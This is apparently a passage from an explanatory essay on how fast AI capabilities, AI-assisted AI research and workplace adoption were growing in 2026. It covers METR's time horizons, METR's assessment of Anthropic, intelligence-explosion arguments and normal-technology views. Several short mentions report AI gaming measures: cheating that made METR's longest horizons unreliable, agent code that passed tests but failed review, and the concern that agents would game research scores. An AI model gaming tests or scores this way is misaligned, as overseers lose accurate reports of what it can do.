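None of these datasets can show that AI caused the speed-up by helping with research. They also don't include the Anthropic data METR used in November to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

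### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Companies can train AI on such problems by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards each correct answer, so progress on them may be unusually fast. Epoch AI raises the same doubt about its own findings, because the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have had less reason to train for. But it has just a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

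METR has checked in several ways whether the trend holds elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten.

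So the rate of improvement carries over to other work better than the horizon does. Even within programming, the horizon depends on which people METR times. On a few problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted. For such problems, a three-hour horizon would correspond to only 10 to 36 minutes of a maintainer's work.

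High benchmark scores also don't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of employees. The index is therefore a limited measure of how useful AI is today, but one test can't show whether performance on office work is improving more slowly than scores on the index.

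### Leaks and tuning

If benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks or publish only flattering results. Epoch AI acknowledges that tuning makes its index overestimate some models' abilities. It runs its own tests and collects independent results to limit selective reporting, but neither prevents tuning. METR keeps some tasks private and tests open models only through hosting companies that don't store the data. The problems from METR's own code were also absent from training data, and AI did about as well on them as expected from its time horizon.

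A constant amount of leakage would raise all the scores without changing their slope. Leakage or tuning could produce a false acceleration only if it got worse around 2024. That is possible, since companies began training much more heavily on checkable problems at about that time, but the same training could also have produced real skill.

### Whether the faster pace can last

The move to reasoning models may have been a one-off. A new training method brings large gains while companies expand it from a small base, and progress can slow once the method takes up much of their computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate for more than one or two years.

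The records followed a steeper line for almost two years. If the new method had raised performance only once, they would have jumped and then returned to the old slope. The warning could still prove correct, because its two-year period runs until early 2027.

Spending can't keep growing at its recent rate either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. That is roughly a 90-fold increase in about three years. Another such increase would take Anthropic's spending to more than $3.5 trillion a year by the end of 2029, over a tenth of current US output.

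Growth in spending will therefore have to slow, and Kwa and colleagues agree that this could lengthen the doubling time. They expect better algorithms to partly compensate, and think automating AI research would more likely shorten the doubling time. The limit on spending matters less for near milestones than for distant ones. If the doubling time is four months, AI would reach a time horizon of one working month less than two years after the May 2026 measurement, so growth in spending would have to slow soon to delay that milestone much.

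## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An AI company can make faster progress by buying more chips, finding a better way to train its models, or having the models do some of the research. Test scores alone can't show which of these happened. Help from the models matters most for the future, because better models could help more and so lead to still better models.

### Good's argument and the exponent r

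In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Even if each machine can design a better one, progress might not speed up. The easy improvements come first, so each machine might take longer over its design than its predecessor did, and AI would then keep improving at a falling rate. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

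A simple model expresses this in one number:

*S* = *R*^*r*

*S* is software quality, meaning capability per unit of computing power. *R* is all the research done so far, and *r* measures how much additional research improves software quality. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the amount done each month is proportional to *S*.

To double *S*, the company has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling the AI is twice as good, so it does research twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the last.

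If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. When the first takes a year, five take 34 months, and on paper an unlimited number fit into 41 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and five take 31 years. At exactly 1, doublings keep arriving once a year. (The exponent β in the AI Futures Project's model is the same quantity upside down, 1/*r*.)

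So the argument depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, and the historical record is a poor guide. When research effort and software both grow steadily, *r* is the logarithm of software's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of effort's. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. That makes *r* about 1.6 if effort doubled each year, but about 0.8 if it quadrupled. Measuring effort by the number of researchers gives a higher *r* than also counting their rapidly growing supply of chips.

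Published conclusions differ on whether the self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to do so. If that strength is measured on the same scale as *r*, his estimate is between 0.1 and 0.2. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

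*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes another attempt, in which the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an explosion only requires AI to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Ideas get harder to find even when *r* is 2, since each doubling then needs 41% more research than the last.

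### Experiments need chips

The simple model leaves out computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers with nowhere to run experiments wouldn't discover much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

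Doubling the labour without adding chips multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, instead of 2. Using that figure in the model makes the feedback loop much weaker.

| *r* | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed if only labour matters | Time needed if the supply of chips is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 0.86 times |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 0.97 times |
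| 1 | 2 times | 1 times | 1.37 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 2.73 times |

With a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds about 1.8, and at 2 the acceleration is barely noticeable.

Companies keep buying chips, so the supply isn't fixed, and progress gets faster whether or not AI helps. AI might also get more out of each chip by choosing better experiments. But the table shows why people who agree about diminishing returns can still disagree about an explosion. The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are guesses too, and a small change in them moves the threshold.

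GovAI stresses that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that copies of an AI researcher running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a popular essay, says that AI's cognitive labour has grown hundreds of times faster than people's. Naam doubts that large groups of AI agents are as effective as many people believe. Under Greenblatt's formula, a thousand times as much labour with the same chips would make progress 1,000^0.55, or about 45, times faster. That is still an enormous speedup, if the formula holds so far outside anyone's experience.

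### A trial that found a slowdown

For a while, the best experiment suggested that AI wasn't helping programmers. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers completed some tasks with AI tools and some without. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet they thought it was making them faster (METR, 2025). METR also gave a small set of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review.

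The result applies to AI tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. The developers' mistake matters more, because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR came to distrust it. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those were probably the people it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken.

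The raw results pointed to a small speed-up, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. That seems right, but the evidence is incomplete, because a trial needs people willing to work without AI for comparison, and they become harder to find as AI improves.

Surveys avoid that problem but have others. In February 2026 Anthropic used a survey of its staff to help argue that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests. It added that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it, a possibility that Anthropic's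 argument did not cover.

Another approach is to count what researchers produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa's estimate is below eight times because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose researchers spent a third of their time on code before and still do. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then multiplies total output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If they spend half their time on code, total output is multiplied by about 2.8.

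Kwa had to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful. Code that takes almost no effort to write may not be worth much, and AI could easily write ten lines where a person would have written four. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

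METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. Different ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

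Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and they help explain why METR found a recent acceleration when Epoch AI's public index had followed a straight line since late 2024.

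METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI alone. METR also thinks other causes probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

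The measured growth rate is fairly solid, but readers can't check most of the reasoning about its cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

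### What Anthropic said about its own speed

Anthropic's public statements about how much AI had sped up its research lagged behind its private ones. In the public version of an August 2026 report, the company wrote that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

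The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at that level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to cross it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI instead of more computing power or other inputs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

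In early November, Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the number. Investors may like to hear that progress is fast, but a higher figure brings more scrutiny from regulators and under its own safety policy. The August wording erred on the low side.

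### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers.

Capability grows through better software and more training compute, and AI researchers directly improve only the software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling total growth from two units to four requires three from software, so software must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

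Software progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Research also gets harder as it advances, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labour. Cotra estimates that labour would have to rise roughly tenfold, but describes this as "very uncertain".

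She compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because a team of ten doesn't accomplish ten times as much as one person.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. This is weak support for that figure, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. In April, Anthropic's employees had estimated a speed-up of 4 times. The models may have improved very quickly over the summer, the estimates may be very imprecise, or both.

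Tadepalli thinks the labour figure could be much lower. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if the supply of chips follows its previous trend. If the company also has 2.5 times as many chips for experiments, 2.5 times as much labour is enough. On this account, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

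METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because experiments are a different use of chips. But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a measurement. Whether the progress is credited to chips or to AI also depends partly on how indirect causes are counted. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, AI indirectly caused the progress they brought. The distinction still matters for future progress, because a loop that needs ever more chips can run no faster than factories can supply them.

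### A late arrival instead of a feedback loop?

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments started in 2024. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of the twofold speed-up in the public Epoch index in 2024, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, and its models then took the lead.

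So each company may have sped up once, by about the same factor, about a year apart. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic sped up later simply because it took longer to make large-scale reinforcement learning work.

This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's view that other causes contributed in late 2025. But METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, and still thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. A new training method should make the trend steeper but fairly straight, then flatter once the method can't be taken much further. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the trend should keep getting steeper unless the work gets harder just as fast. A year of data is too short to tell these two patterns apart, especially with so few models.

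Few people expected a speed-up this large. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A surprise this large should increase confidence that AI is having a large effect, but also suspicion that something else is contributing.

### What the agents do all day

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Patel, Claude "leads" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. GovAI describes this as work that AI completes with only high-level supervision.

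That share alone wouldn't allow a large speed-up. If AI had done its 26% instantly and people had done the other 74% at their old pace, research would have gone 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Cotra's tenfold figure is close to right, AI must also save people a lot of time on the work they still lead.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than the research staff, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one worked by a human. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although researchers had many more chips to run them on.

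Most of these measure activity. An agent that runs for eight hours might do a week's work or none. A decline in requests for help may be a better sign, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to cause it. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

People still had to steer the agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI's staff still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. As AI takes over the easier tasks, the remaining ones take up more of the researchers' time and limit how fast research can go. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit too.

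In November a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, emphasises that success varied widely between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involve writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

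An invented example shows what a rise from 23% to 46% might be worth. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time per task | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
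| 75% | 1.25 hours | 2.4 times |
| 95% | 0.65 hours | 4.6 times |

The benefit grows slowly at first and then quickly as agents become more reliable. An agent that fails most of the time is barely worth using, which may be why AI seemed to do little for research until recently. The example also suggests that a tenfold speed-up, if Anthropic has one, requires either agents much more reliable than OpenAI's were in October or tasks on which a failed attempt is still useful.

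### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam is a futurist and science fiction author who was early to predict how cheap solar power and batteries would become. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he doubts that this feedback loop is strong enough to cause runaway progress.

Naam argues, in Smith's summary, that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability brings a smaller gain in research speed, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. Later evidence has weakened that last claim, which he made in September, about six weeks before METR published its assessment. His argument about resources has held up better. Garicano and Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but they find that each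 unit of progress has cost more than the one before.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), his November follow-up, focuses on how long a task AI can handle inside the companies. He uses Epoch AI's index to extend METR's time horizons, and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. He then estimates the same horizon from the companies' data on real research tasks, and gets about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark figure is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

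The twelve-minute figure may be so low largely because it requires an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon must be around two hours, roughly ten times their 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is only four to six times the 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents evidently fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, as critics have suggested to Naam. If a quarter of them were, no AI could succeed at more than 75%.

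Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam can't test this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and he calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace. METR also recognises the weakness of its benchmarks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

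Naam's data show that time horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can reliably do at work. The data are less useful for judging an explosion, because the loop depends on how much faster research goes, and an unreliable agent can still speed it up. His calculation that the loop is five to ten times too weak is more relevant, but also harder to reconcile with METR's findings. Still, a weak loop doesn't rule out a one-time doubling of the pace. With an *r* of 0.2, AI could make research much faster when it first became useful, and diminishing returns would then slow progress down again.

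### Can AI researchers check their own work?

The podcaster Patel answers several critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel's comparison of AI research with mathematics assumes that a computer can check the results of both.

A reader who uses AI at work wrote that it was nowhere near as good as Patel claimed. Patel largely agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and thinks it may stay that way until it becomes good at AI research. Patel expects AI to then make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, which would fix most of its other weaknesses. If this is right, AI's poor performance in ordinary jobs is weak evidence about how close that acceleration is.

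Cindy Wu objects that although AI can improve a score, somebody has to define a score that captures what people want and that AI can't game. Wu thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which the first stage of training directly improves. Others are how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it can solve, and whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

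These tests are sensible, but Wu's worry about gaming remains. Cheating has already made METR's longest time horizons unreliable. A measure good enough for people comparing a few ideas may fail when thousands of agents try to raise it.

Patel's best evidence concerns training data. Wu had complained that the argument treats producing good data as a detail. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the public training datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Neither requires expertise outside machine learning, so an automated AI researcher could presumably do both.

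The study covers public data for the first stage of training. It doesn't show that a company can train an AI to be a good surgeon or manager by filtering or generating data, since those skills may depend on experience that nobody has written down. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can't get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. If so, faster research inside a data centre would produce AIs that were superb at programming and mathematics long before it produced one that was better than people at everything.

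Patel answers that general methods spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models became useful elsewhere. But they didn't become equally useful everywhere. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace a video editor.

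## How fast AI is changing work and the economy

An AI that could replace video editors would still take time to do so, because studios would have to try it, learn which jobs to trust it with, and reorganise their work around it. Some researchers think these steps, more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast society changes.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools under human control. They describe this gradual change as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

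### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, which are the invention of AI methods, the development of products built on them, early adoption, and the deeper changes that follow. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and some factors that slow it.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
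| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps users | AI that is capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising companies, changing laws and norms |

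A language model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Unreliability also makes it harder to turn a model into a useful product. If an agent processes nine invoices out of ten correctly and nobody knows which one is wrong, somebody has to check all ten. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and others have proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

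The last two stages are slow because people have to change their habits, and then organisations and governments have to change their rules, which often requires many parties to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the obvious drawbacks. Slow adoption can also hold back the earlier stages. Self-driving cars took decades partly because improving them required using them on real roads.

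If this is right, the speed at which AI gains new abilities matters less than it seems to. AI causes benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it, so society has many chances to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect whether people accept their view, since they never predicted that capabilities would stall. Data on adoption could refute their view, but benchmark results can't.

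### The forty years of the electric motor

Their historical comparison is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied in 1990. According to Buteau's summary in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central generating stations opened, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1920, some forty years after the first stations opened.

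The economic benefits came later still. Productivity growth accelerated by about five percentage points in the decade from 1919 to 1929, and David linked this to the motors factories had installed.

At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let engineers arrange a factory in the order of the work instead of around a shaft. You On AI's *The Electric Motor Transition* attributes the delay to this rebuilding more than to any weakness in the motors.

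The comparison shows that a technology can work well for decades before it changes economic statistics. AI may not take forty years, though, because the earlier delay depended on how quickly buildings and machinery could be replaced, and AI may require much less of that.

Even if AI is adopted successfully, it may raise economic growth only temporarily. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb with the dynamo and the microscope. Light bulbs raised output per hour as they spread, but the extra growth stopped once everyone had them. Dynamos kept growth higher for longer by making many other inventions possible, and microscopes did so by improving research. Whether AI resembles the microscope depends largely on whether it can keep speeding up science, including AI research.

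### Users, hours and revenue in 2026

The share of people who have tried AI has grown very quickly. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of American adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% use it every day. The CCIA is a trade association for technology companies. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users.

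Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such totals. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had only 200 million a year later, so they concluded that curious people had signed up early and growth had then slowed. That slowdown proved a poor guide to later growth. More broadly, they object that user counts don't show how much people use AI or for what. For instance, most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year.

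*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of US employees use AI at least once a week. A survey described in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. But only 6.3% of all work hours involved AI, and it saved an estimated 2.2% of total hours. If AI users work as many hours as everyone else, they spend an average of about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week using AI and save about two.

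*How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes adoption as widespread across professions but shallow within them, and dependent on each worker's willingness to learn. Even frequent users mostly report doing the same job a little faster. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think. This resembles early factory electrification, when owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the old belts. The gains are also uneven. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) finds that employees who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already.

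Revenue has grown much faster than any of this. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). One way to compare such different quantities is by how long each would take to double at its recent rate.

| Quantity | Recent change | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
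| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year | about 3 months |
| Length of software task AI can do | METR's trend since 2024 | about 4 months |
| Share of US work hours that involve AI | 4.1% to 6.3% in 18 months | about 29 months |
| US adults who have ever used generative AI | 45% to 75% in two years | about 33 months |
| Employed US adults who use AI for work | 40.7% to 45.2% in six months | about 40 months |

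Shares can't keep doubling at their recent pace for long, since no share can pass 100%. The figure for work hours also assumes that the older and newer estimates are comparable. Still, AI's abilities and its makers' income have been doubling several times a year, while its use at work has been doubling every two or three years, a gap wide enough to remain even if the estimates are off by a good deal.

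Revenue can grow this fast without much effect on the economy because it started so small. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, which is about 0.3% of US output, and some of that came from abroad. Part of the growth also comes from existing customers, including programmers who run many agents at once, so revenue can rise without many new people taking up AI.

### Jobs and growth

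Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. Their forecasts in most other areas were too cautious. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), although hiring had stalled.

Stable total employment can hide losses in one part of the job market. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers never filled the missing jobs, so the shortfall doesn't show up as layoffs. The report suggests AI as a possible cause, but AI can't be the whole explanation, because the decline began when the best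 models could barely finish a programming task that takes a person four minutes.

AI's effect would be hard to see in the productivity figures even if AI were helping a great deal. If workers turned all of the 2.2% of hours they save into extra output, that would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to the survey. Productivity growth normally varies by more than that from year to year. The official statistics will also miss any saved time that people use to finish early or take longer breaks.

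AI use at work has exceeded forecasts, unlike changes in jobs and output. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. The longer-range forecast may prove more accurate. If use keeps growing at its recent rate, AI will be involved in 18% of work hours at the start of 2030, almost exactly what LEAP's median expert predicted for that year. Todd expected 12% by 2027 and thinks this could still happen, though the share would have to nearly double in at most 19 months.

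### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

These numbers fit the normal-technology view better than they fit predictions of sudden upheaval. When the AI 2027 group asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they said it would look much like 2025, which still seems about right for most workplaces. They also point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the years to 2026 were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has acknowledged.

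They have since become less confident that their thesis would hold if AI began to improve itself. In their guide, they argued that it would, because much of what limits AI lies outside the technology itself, though they admitted in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. O'Reilly also quotes Narayanan saying that self-improvement wouldn't be an exception. By July 2026, that exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a speech to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" such as self-improvement.

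Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep" over it, and argues that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The speech came two months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and four months before METR estimated that AI had helped double Anthropic's pace.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. It hadn't clearly done so by mid-2026, but the best systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters.

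### Replies to the normal-technology view

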